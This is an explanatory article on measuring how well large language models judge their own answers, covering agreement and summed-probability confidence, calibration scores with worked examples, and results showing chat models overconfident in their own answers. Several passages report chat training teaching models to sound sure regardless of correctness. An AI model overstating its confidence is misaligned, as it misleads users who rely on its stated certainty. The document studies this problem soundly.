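| Stated in a second prompt | 63.6 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| P(True), token probability | 79.2 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
| P(True), share of repeated replies | 79.3 | 75.5 | 68.1 | 63.5 |
| Probability of the answer, per token | 77.6 | 71.0 | 80.9 | 73.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.8 | 45.2 | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 35.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |

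Agreement was 3 points higher than the model's accuracy on one-answer questions (48.0%) and 26 points lower than its accuracy on six-answer questions (61.7%). The confidence the model stated with its answer barely changed and never fell below 92%. This stability has little value, because the stated confidence was still 31 points too high on the six-answer questions and hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

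The average P(True) was also fairly steady. The researchers' explanation is that checking one proposed name doesn't require choosing among several good ones. But P(True) became worse at picking out errors on the mixed questions, where its AUROC fell by 6.2 points, compared with 4.9 points for agreement.

Wang and colleagues write that nearly all existing methods collapse on mixed questions. That is too strong for AUROC, since agreement still had the highest figure in the table. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) concluded in *MAQA*, an earlier test with multi-answer questions, that methods based on entropy and agreement remain effective. Both findings can hold because agreement can still rank answers usefully across a set of questions, even when its value for a particular answer is far too low. A fixed cutoff is risky for this reason, since discarding every answer with agreement below 0.5 would remove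 acetaminophen.

Questions in MACE have at most six right answers, whereas a question about Australia's animals may have hundreds. Agreement between replies would presumably be much less reliable there, since even a model with perfect knowledge might name each animal only once or twice in 20 replies.

### Why larger models lose more confidence

Agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 5.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B from questions with one right answer to questions with six. It fell by 17.5 points for GPT-4o but only 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini.

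Wang and colleagues think this happens because larger models have learned more of the right answers and so alternate among more of them. A small model that has learned only "ibuprofen" will give that answer every time and appear very sure. To test this explanation, they counted how many different answers each model gave with more than negligible probability. Larger models gave more, and the gap widened as the number of right answers grew.

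They also checked whether agreement was lower on questions where a model gave more different answers. The correlation was strong for GPT-4o (−0.82 on one-answer questions and −0.68 on six-answer questions) and for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.1 70B, it shrank from −0.39 on one-answer questions to −0.06 on six-answer questions, so it provides little support where the problem is worst. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove much, because replies that spread over more answers must agree less, whether the answers are right or wrong. The comparison between large and small models is better evidence.

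### Adding up the probability of several answers

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is Semantic Confidence Aggregation. It takes the 20 sampled replies and adds up their probabilities:

confidence = p(reply 1) + p(reply 2) + … + p(reply 20)

The full version first groups replies by meaning and ignores groups whose total falls below a threshold. It worked about as well without the threshold, and in that case the grouping doesn't change the sum.

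The idea is that a model with several good answers should get credit for all of them, while unlikely replies add almost nothing. But the sum counts a repeated reply every time it appears, which means it can exceed 1 and isn't a probability. It also means that the penalty for having many right answers doesn't disappear. Suppose the model's probabilities match the headache replies: 0.6 for ibuprofen, 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.05 for each of two wrong drugs. The sum is:

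12 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 9.1

The score for the Tylenol question, with 0.9 for the right ingredient and 0.05 for each of two wrong ones, is 18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 = 16.3. The model is equally accurate on both questions, but its score on the headache drug question is 44% lower.

The measured gain is therefore small. On the mixed questions, the new method gave Llama 3.1 70B an AUROC of 76.7, compared with 75.3 for agreement. It came first for four of the five other open models reported, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The exception was Qwen2.5 32B, where P(True) scored 77.0 and the new method 73.8. On 500 ordinary single-answer questions from another test, agreement scored 78.0 and the new method 75.6.

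The method needs the probability of every reply, so it can't be used with many commercial models. Using each group's share of the replies instead doesn't work without a threshold, because the shares always add up to 1. With a threshold, this version reached 73.0, worse than plain agreement.

### Confidence in one item, in some item and in the whole list

A summed score of this kind applies to the question as a whole. It can suggest that the model will name a good headache drug, but it can't show which entry on a list is wrong. For a list, "how sure is the model?" can mean several things, and the number can differ widely depending on which is meant.

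Suppose a model lists three foods and is well calibrated, with a confidence of 0.9 in carrots, 0.8 in papaya and 0.3 in raspberries. If the three are independent:

- the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.986;
- the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216;
- the expected number of right entries is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.

In practice, answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. This lowers the chance that at least one is right and raises the chance that all are right. The expected number of right answers is 2 whether or not the answers are linked, so it is the safest figure to report for a whole list.

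A model may also need very little knowledge to be highly confident that it will get a question right. Kadavath and colleagues mention a request for a composite number between 1 and 100 (a whole number that divides evenly by something other than 1 and itself). Random guesses would be right about three times in four. Lucky guesses probably also explain part of the rise in accuracy on MACE, because a guess is more likely to be right when six answers count as correct.

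### Asking before or after the answer

A model could also estimate its chances of being right before it answers, which would avoid generating a long and unreliable list. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, its predictions separated those it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 86. When they trained it only on trivia, it did much worse on some other tasks, with an AUROC of 61 on predicting the last word of a passage and 62 on school mathematics problems.

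In *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict from a chat model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. They used four open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and compared a version that used the activity at the end of the question with versions that used the activity during the answer. They measured the share of questions for which the yes-or-no prediction was correct.

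For Llama 3 8B on questions that people had typed into Google, predictions made before the model answered were correct 73.8% of the time, and those made afterward were correct 75.4% of the time. This is only slightly better than always predicting failure, which would be correct 72.5% of the time because the model got only 27.5% of these questions right. Multiple-choice questions give better evidence. The same model got 62.5% of those right, so always predicting success would be correct 62.5% of the time, while its predictions were correct 72.0% of the time before the answer and 74.0% after it. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 62.9% before and 68.7% after, compared with 57.8% for always predicting failure.

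Asking a model how sure it is after it answers usually works better than asking before, though often by only a few points. The exceptions include Qwen2 7B on questions that require several facts, where asking before worked better.

A single prediction before the answer suits questions that a model either can or can't answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which also examines whether a model knows enough to answer a query, limits its tests to questions with clear-cut answers. A single prediction doesn't suit the vitamin A question, because GPT-4 can answer it only in part. For lists, an advance estimate is more useful for deciding how many entries to request.

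### Choosing a method for a list

Many researchers can reach a model only through an interface that returns text, so they can measure its confidence only by stated numbers, repeated verdicts or agreement among its answers. Agreement was clearly the best of these for Llama 3.1 70B on MACE, but those questions ask for one answer and have at most six right ones. In a long list, a rare but correct food would get the same low agreement score as a wrong one, and rare foods are the ones in doubt. Separate verdicts on each entry are more sensible there, though their advantage on long lists has not yet been tested. One way to collect them is as follows.

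1. **Turn each entry into a complete claim.** "Raspberries provide at least 20% of the recommended daily amount of vitamin A per serving and are low in fat" is better than "raspberries", because the model and the fact-checker then judge the same thing.
2. **Ask about each claim in a new conversation.** The model should not see the original list, which might sway it towards approval. A suitable prompt is "Is this claim true, false or impossible for you to judge? Reason first, then give your verdict."
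3. **Repeat the prompt five or ten times.** The share of "true" verdicts is the confidence. For a list of 78 foods, five repeats take 390 short queries. If the provider does return token probabilities, a single true-or-false question without reasoning is cheaper and gives a finer scale.
4. **Ask again in different words.** GPT-4's answers about raspberries changed with the wording. Ni and colleagues built a method on this principle. It turns a question into several multiple-choice versions and lowers the confidence if the model seems sure of one version and unsure of another. This improved the detection of questions the model couldn't answer by about 5%. Their version reads internal activity, but anyone can reword a question.
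5. **Use agreement between lists as extra support.** The researcher requests the whole list 20 times and records how many lists contain each entry. Ibuprofen and acetaminophen can both appear in all 20, so they no longer compete. A rare entry may still appear in only two lists and be right, so a low count shouldn't count against it. A high count isn't proof either, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every list.
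6. **Check a sample by hand.** The same model can average 95% with one prompt and 64% with another, so a confidence of 0.8 has no fixed meaning until someone has checked how many answers with that score are right. The sample should cover many questions, with a few entries from each.

Stated percentages are the easiest to get, since the model can add one to every entry as it writes the list. They may be good enough for a quick ranking, but on MACE the percentage stated with the answer was the weakest of the methods in the table. A "95%" beside an entry such as raspberries therefore gives a reader very little information about whether that entry is correct.

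## Scoring the self-assessment

To score how well a model judges its own answers, a researcher needs the model's confidence in each answer and a label from the fact-check, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is unqualified. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most current benchmarks already provide both. But they found no calibration score in the technical reports and model cards of the nine model families they reviewed, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

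### Three scores for twenty answers

Suppose a model lists 20 foods. It gives ten of them a confidence of 90%, and six of those are right. It gives the other ten 60%, and five of those are right. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 55%, so it is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as:

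ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With one bin for each confidence level, the 20 foods give:

ECE = 10/20 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 10/20 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence, *p*, and its label, *y*:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36 = 5.9, and dividing by the 20 answers gives 0.295.

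AUROC measures discrimination. To calculate it, the researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong one. A pair is a win if the right answer has the higher confidence, and a tie counts as half a win:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs

Pairing each of the 11 right foods with each of the 9 wrong ones gives 99 pairs. The right food has the higher confidence in 6 × 5 = 30 pairs, and the two are tied in 6 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 49. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (30 + 24.5) / 99 = 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Unlike AUROC, ECE and the Brier score are better when lower, and 0 is perfect.

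### What each score misses

The weaknesses of the three scores show up when the same 20 answers get different confidences.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first ten, 60% for the rest | 0.20 | 0.295 | 0.55 |
| 55% for every answer | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 60% for the first ten, 50% for the rest | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 51% for each right answer, 49% for each wrong one | 0.49 | 0.240 | 1 |

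The model that assigns 55% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE but no discrimination, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reporting ECE alone. The model in the last row has perfect discrimination but by far the worst ECE.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes those two models. It combines calibration, resolution and uncertainty (*EpiCaR*, 2026). For the original confidences, calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, (0.3² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.05. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall 55%, and here it is 0.05² = 0.0025. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The score is 0.05 − 0.0025 + 0.2475 = 0.295, most of which reflects how often the model is right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence would score 0.0475 without any ability to pick out its errors.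 Brier scores are therefore safest for comparing methods on the same answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 0.55 if they were 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once people are using a model, because the confidences may be meaningless as numbers. But discrimination matters more to someone who wants to remove bad entries from a list, because poor calibration is easier to repair. The third row of the table replaces 90% and 60% with each group's accuracy, which brings ECE to zero and leaves AUROC unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe this method, histogram binning, and note that the accuracies should come from a separate set of answers.

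AUROC can also be misleading when it pools answers from many lists. Suppose the ten answers at 90% confidence are all Australian animals and the ten at 60% are all capitals. The pooled AUROC is 0.55, but the AUROC within each list is 0.5 because every answer in the list has the same confidence. The confidence scores give some indication of which question is easier, but none of which entries are wrong. Researchers who want to measure how well confidence identifies wrong entries should form pairs only within the same list.

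### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can greatly change ECE. In the last row of the table, two bins that meet at 50% give an ECE of 0.49. A single bin from 40% to 60% gives 0.05, because it contains all 20 answers, with an average confidence of 50.1% and an accuracy of 55%. The model's confidence is too low on its right answers and too high on its wrong ones, and these gaps cancel when both kinds of answer fall in the same bin.

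Narrow bins can overstate calibration error, because each contains few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, the chance that exactly nine are right is only about 39%. With ten answers at 90% and ten at 60%, the same model would have an average ECE of about 0.10. With 100 answers at each level, the average would be about 0.03, and with 1,000, about 0.01.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed this with a million simulated samples from a perfectly calibrated model. Each sample had 200 predictions in 15 bins of equal width, the most common setting at the time. The measured error was consistently large, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them. They found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, and that the best number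 of bins grows with the sample size. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), it grows only with the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the number of bins requires about eight times as many answers.

Bins of equal width work especially poorly for chat models, because a model that states at least 90% confidence for almost every entry will leave most of ten bins nearly empty. If the model uses only a few round numbers, each number can have its own bin. Otherwise, Roelofs and colleagues suggest starting with two bins that hold equal numbers of entries and increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next.

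Resampling whole questions gives an error bar for ECE but doesn't remove this bias. To estimate the bias, a researcher can keep the model's confidences and replace the labels with random ones, marking an answer at 90% confidence "right" with probability 0.9. The average ECE over many such draws is what a perfectly calibrated model would get. This average will be somewhat too low for lists, because real errors cluster by question.

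### GPT-4's verdicts against the fact-check

Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a verdict on each tail answer rather than a confidence, so they can't report any of these scores directly. Instead, they report the percentage of all tail answers that had each combination of verdict and fact-check result. The totals below are calculated from those percentages.

| Fact-check | GPT-4: incorrect | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: unverifiable | Total |
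|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 20.98 | 8.37 | 2.25 | 31.60 |
| Correct | 9.30 | 47.77 | 2.78 | 59.85 |
| Unverifiable | 3.30 | 3.73 | 1.52 | 8.55 |
| Total | 33.58 | 59.87 | 6.55 | 100 |

GPT-4 called 59.87% of its tail answers correct, and 59.85% were. The two figures nearly match only because two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Unqualified answers that GPT-4 called correct made up 12.10% of all its tail answers, and correct answers that it failed to call correct made up 12.08%. It therefore endorsed 30.1% of its unqualified answers (12.10 / 40.15) and failed to endorse 20.2% of its correct ones (12.08 / 59.85).

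Ni and colleagues score yes-or-no judgements by these two shares of all answers, which they call overconfidence and conservativeness. A model can score high on their "overconfidence" even when its average confidence is right, as happened here.

The verdicts matched the fact-check for 70.27% of the answers (20.98 + 47.77 + 1.52), only 10.42 points more than if the model had judged every answer correct (59.85%). Given how often each label occurs, 47.0% would match by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.703 − 0.470) / (1 − 0.470) = 0.44, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If incorrect and unverifiable answers count as one category, agreement rises to 75.8% and kappa to 0.50.

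The disagreement rates that Wen and colleagues report don't match their table. They give 28.47% beside the table and 28.77% in the introduction, but the six cells where the verdicts differ add up to 29.73%. The nine cells add up to exactly 100%, so the mistake is probably in the addition. It is too small to affect any conclusion.

GPT-4's verdicts would still have been useful to a reader. Of the answers it endorsed, 79.8% were correct, compared with 30.1% of the others. Deleting the answers it didn't endorse would have cut the share of unqualified tail answers from 40% to 20%, but would also have removed a fifth of the correct answers. As a yes-or-no signal, endorsement has an AUROC of 0.75.

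Treating the verdicts as certain gives a poor Brier score. If "correct" counts as 100% confidence that the answer is right and any other verdict as 0%, the score is 0.242, slightly worse than the 0.240 from giving every answer a 60% chance of being right. Counting "correct" as 80% and the other verdicts as 30% improves the score to 0.181.

"Unverifiable" was GPT-4's least informative verdict. GPT-4 gave it to 6.55% of the answers, but according to the fact-check, 42% of those answers were correct and only 23% were unverifiable. For answers that were unverifiable in the fact-check, GPT-4's most common verdict was "correct".

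### Verdicts on another model's answers

GPT-4 also judged the new answers that LLaMA-2-13B had produced for 200 of the questions. The results look far worse.

| Fact-check | GPT-4: incorrect | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.04 | 9.53 | 11.31 | 20.88 |
| Correct | 23.97 | 37.54 | 13.61 | 75.12 |
| Unverifiable | 3.18 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 4.01 |
| Total | 27.19 | 47.90 | 24.92 | 100 |

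The fact-check found 75.12% of these answers correct, but GPT-4 endorsed only 47.90%. Its verdicts disagreed with the fact-check on 62.43% of the answers, and agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.09). The answers GPT-4 endorsed were correct 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest, so its verdict was a weak guide to whether an answer was correct.

The comparison can't establish that GPT-4 judges its own answers better than another model's, or that it is more inclined to accept them, because the two sets contain different answers. The second set consists of answers missing from GPT-4's lists, and one reason for an answer to be missing is that GPT-4 gets the fact wrong. For example, GPT-4 might well have listed plantains if it had classed them as rich in vitamin A. The second set therefore over-represents facts that GPT-4 is likely to misjudge, whoever proposed the answer.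 The prompt also didn't mention which model had written the answer. To isolate the effect of authorship, a test would show a model the same answers twice, once as its own and once as someone else's.

Only 0.04% of the answers in the table were labeled incorrect by both GPT-4 and the fact-check, and none were labeled unverifiable by both. The 0.04% figure is also suspiciously low. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, we would expect 5.7% (0.2088 × 0.2719), and for GPT-4's own answers the figure is 20.98%.

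The most likely reason is that Wen and colleagues left such answers out. They were collecting LLaMA-2-13B answers that were correct where GPT-4 had missed them, or that GPT-4 misjudged. These two categories cover every cell of the table except the two that are empty or nearly empty. According to the introduction, nearly 50% of LLaMA-2-13B's answers belong to one of the categories, but in the table practically all of them do. Wen and colleagues don't mention a filter, but one would explain the difference. It would also help explain why most of the capitals on LLaMA-2-13B's printed list are wrong, although three quarters of its answers in the table are correct.

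If so, both the 75% and the 62% are too high for LLaMA-2-13B's new answers. As a rough correction, about 48 of every 100 answers would be in the table, about 33 would repeat GPT-4's list (judging by the overlap in words), and the other 19 would be ones GPT-4 rightly rejected. Of the 67 new answers, about 54% would then be correct, and GPT-4 would have misjudged about 45%.

### When the fact-check is wrong

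All these scores treat the fact-check as the truth, so they count its mistakes as the model's. A wrong label changes the measured accuracy in a bin but not the confidence, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes for a variant of ECE. If a fact-check reverses 10% of its labels at random, answers that are right 90% of the time will appear right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model that gives these answers 90% confidence will look overconfident by 8 percentage points, and its Brier score will rise from 0.09 to 0.154.

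Random mistakes also pull AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels reversed at a rate *e*, which is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e

At a rate of 10%, a true AUROC of 0.75 falls to 0.70 and a kappa of 0.50 falls to 0.40. These losses affect every method alike, so the best method still ranks first if there are enough answers.

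Label errors that aren't random can change which judge ranks higher. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the probabilities that two automatic judges, JEV and GPT-6, gave for the same 240 answers. With the dataset's original labels, JEV had the better Brier score and ECE. After people corrected 28 labels, GPT-6 did better on both, although neither judge's probabilities had changed.

The greatest danger is that the fact-check makes the same mistakes as the model. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that AUROC comes out too high when a checker tends to pass wrong answers that the model is confident in. They warn in particular against using the same model to judge the answers and to supply the confidence estimates. Wen and colleagues came close to this when they used Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 models, to check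 GPT-4's answers.

An invented figure shows how much this could matter. GPT-4 and the fact-check both called 47.77% of tail answers correct. Suppose 5 percentage points of those were wrong. GPT-4 would then have endorsed 59.87% of its answers when only 54.85% were correct, so it would have overestimated its accuracy on average. It would have endorsed 37.9% of its unqualified answers instead of 30.1%, and true agreement would be 65.3% instead of 70.3%.

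Rare answers can create a similar link between the model's confidence and the checker's errors, even when the two share no beliefs. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could make a model less confident and also make a checker more likely to reject a correct answer. For example, a model listing foods may give low confidence to an obscure but correct fruit, and a checker who finds no source may mark it "unverifiable". The low confidence then counts as correctly spotting an error, which raises AUROC.

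Using several judges from different developers, with varied prompts, makes the scores less dependent on any one judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing AUROC separately with each judge and averaging the results. In their tests, averaging over four judges roughly halved the random variation in the score. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges make, so people still need to check a sample by hand.

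That sample should include answers on which the model and the fact-check agree. Researchers often recheck only the disagreements, as SAFE's developers did. If a recheck shows that GPT-4 was right in a disagreement, as it seems to have been about Rome, its score rises. But rechecking only disagreements misses the wrong answers that both GPT-4 and the fact-check accepted, which would lower the score if they were found.

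## How well chat models judge their own answers

GPT-4 endorsed about 60% of its tail answers, and about 60% were correct, so on average it was neither overconfident nor underconfident. Most other tests of chat models show clear overconfidence. Those tests use different questions and measure confidence differently, and many present the answer as the model's own, which Wen and colleagues did not do.

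### Base models and chat models

OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) shows that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated in the base model but clearly less so after the training that made it a chat model.

Newer models can judge their own answers better than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

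The early comparisons did not show whether the training or the chat format made calibration worse. A chat model normally receives text laid out as a conversation, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, while a base model receives plain text. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separated the two effects by testing six open models as the base version, the chat version with a plain prompt, and the chat version with the chat format. They used questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and measured confidence as the probability of the token for the answer's letter. The table shows ECE in percentage points.

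| Model | Base model | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Chat training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with chat training and another 1.1 with the chat format.

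The average hides a wide range. The total increase was 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 36 for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B got 58.1% of the questions right, so an ECE of 42 is about what it would get by giving nearly 100% to every answer it chose. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but this model's Brier score is too high for that, so these scores probably cover the chosen answer only.)

Most people don't see token probabilities, so the researchers also asked the models directly how confident they were. They used P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven grades from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. This time they asked about each of the four options separately. With P(True), average ECE rose from 9.6 points for the base models to 28.8 for the chat models. It rose from 39.3 to 60.8 with percentages and from 34.0 to 50.1 with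 grades.

Asking for a number therefore doesn't solve the problem. But these figures come from a test in which three quarters of the proposed answers are wrong, which heavily penalizes a model that tends to approve answers. The figures would probably be lower if most of the answers were right.

### The same answer, as the model's or the user's

In their second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense changed only who appeared to have given the answer. In one version, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn gives the answer, and the user then asks how likely it is to be right. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer. They again tested all four answer options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were wrong ones that the researchers had inserted.

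Confidence was higher for "own" answers than for the user's, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with grades. Depending on the method, the confidences in a question's four options added up to 198–315% for "own" answers and 135–243% for the user's, when they should add up to 100%.

The effect was far from uniform. Stated percentages rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

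Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would produce the opposite results. The researchers suggest that a model treats the presence of an answer in its own turn as evidence for the answer, since it would otherwise have written something else. The wording may have contributed a little, because the prompts for percentages and grades asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

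Most of this work used multiple-choice questions and open models, but the researchers also found the effect on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the options. The MMLU questions without options are the closest of these to an entry on a list. On them, confidence in "own" answers was higher by 7.5 points with P(True), 16.5 with percentages and 19.6 with grades. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tried, the differences on ordinary MMLU questions were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

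### How much the remedy helps

The remedy is to paste the model's answer into the user's message and ask about it there. It needs no retraining and works through any chat interface. Across the six open models, it cut average expected calibration error (ECE) from 28.8 to 19.0 points with P(True), from 60.8 to 42.9 with percentages, and from 50.1 to 24.0 with grades. With grades, the chat models were then better calibrated than the base models.

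With grades, confidence fell by 26.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 26.1. With percentages, they fell by 18.1 and 17.9. Since most of the options were wrong, subtracting the same amount from every confidence would have lowered ECE about as much, so the drop in ECE doesn't establish that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some evidence suggests that the model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they are presented as the user's. In a plot of individual answers, a group of wrong ones got a confidence near 0 when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. An AUROC for each framing would show how common this is, but the paper gives only ECE, Brier scores and average confidence.

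The remedy can also lower confidence too far. Suppose a model gives its tail answers an average confidence of 75% and 60% of them are right. Lowering that confidence by 10 points would bring it close to the model's actual accuracy, but lowering it by 27 points would leave it at 48%, which is 12 points too low instead of 15 too high. A researcher needs some fact-checked answers to tell which has happened.

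Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each tail answer in a new question that named no author, which is close to the remedy. That may be one reason GPT-4 didn't overestimate its accuracy. Asking "Are you sure about number 46?" under a finished list presents the answer as the model's own, so the model is more likely to approve it.

### Why chat training might raise confidence

A base model learns from a penalty that favours honest probabilities. For each token of the training text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If "carrots" comes next in 30% of similar passages, the average penalty for a model that gives it probability p, and everything else 1 − p, is:

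−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is exactly 0.3. Statisticians call a penalty with this property proper.

The later stages of chat training often rely instead on people or an automatic grader to choose the better of two replies. The developers then adjust the model to favour replies like the chosen one. This process does nothing to keep the probability of "carrots" at 0.3.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model, Mistral 7B. The second was the base model after further training on example conversations, which uses a proper penalty. The third was the second version after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated. This is good evidence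 about which stage harms calibration, because each version was built from the previous one, but it covers only one family of models.

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compares three models that read images, LLaVA 7B, LLaVA 13B and Qwen-VL, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some datasets but improved on more of them. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' account, under which LLaVA's fine-tuning shouldn't have harmed calibration much because it used example answers and no preference comparisons.

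*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* summarises three other explanations:

- Leng and colleagues (2025) examined reward models, which score replies during chat training. These often gave higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they were correct. A chat model trained to raise its score would then learn to sound sure.
- Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame what they call preference collapse. As a model learns to produce the preferred reply, it neglects alternatives that could also be right, and its probability piles up on one answer.
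- Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that training on instructions, and the use of synthetic data, were the main causes.

The first explanation applies most naturally to stated percentages, and the second to token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, so both could be true. The third is harder to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that their model stayed fairly well calibrated after training on example conversations. The MMLU experiment with six chat models doesn't show which explanations are right, because the researchers compared only the base models with the finished chat models. Another suspected cause is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

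### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures for recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions with short, definite answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in 2025. Each model gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The published calibration error is a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

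The figures below for the four OpenAI models come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The others are Scale AI's results as of February 2026, as listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 57 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
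| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 50 |

o3's stated confidence had no clear relation to whether it was right, although o3 appears to be the best calibrated of these models. Its confidences averaged 55% and were spread almost evenly over the whole range. When Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, o3's calibration error was 36, hardly worse than with its own confidence. On a test where models mostly fail, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower numbers.

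On easy questions, o3 was underconfident. It got 96.7% of school mathematics problems right but stated an average confidence of 84%. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer, its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although it still gave no explanation.

Accuracy on the exam has since risen a lot. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, the most accurate model got 25.3% right, with a calibration error of 50. On a later version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026 or after, the top model gets 54.8% right, with an error of 39. Higher accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee better calibration, since two models just below the top one have nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51.

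### How the exam exaggerates overconfidence

The exam includes only questions that several leading models got wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. If the exam keeps only the 100 that the model got wrong, it will score 0% on them with 90% confidence. Later models weren't used to select questions, but they often share the mistakes of earlier ones, so some of the effect probably remains.

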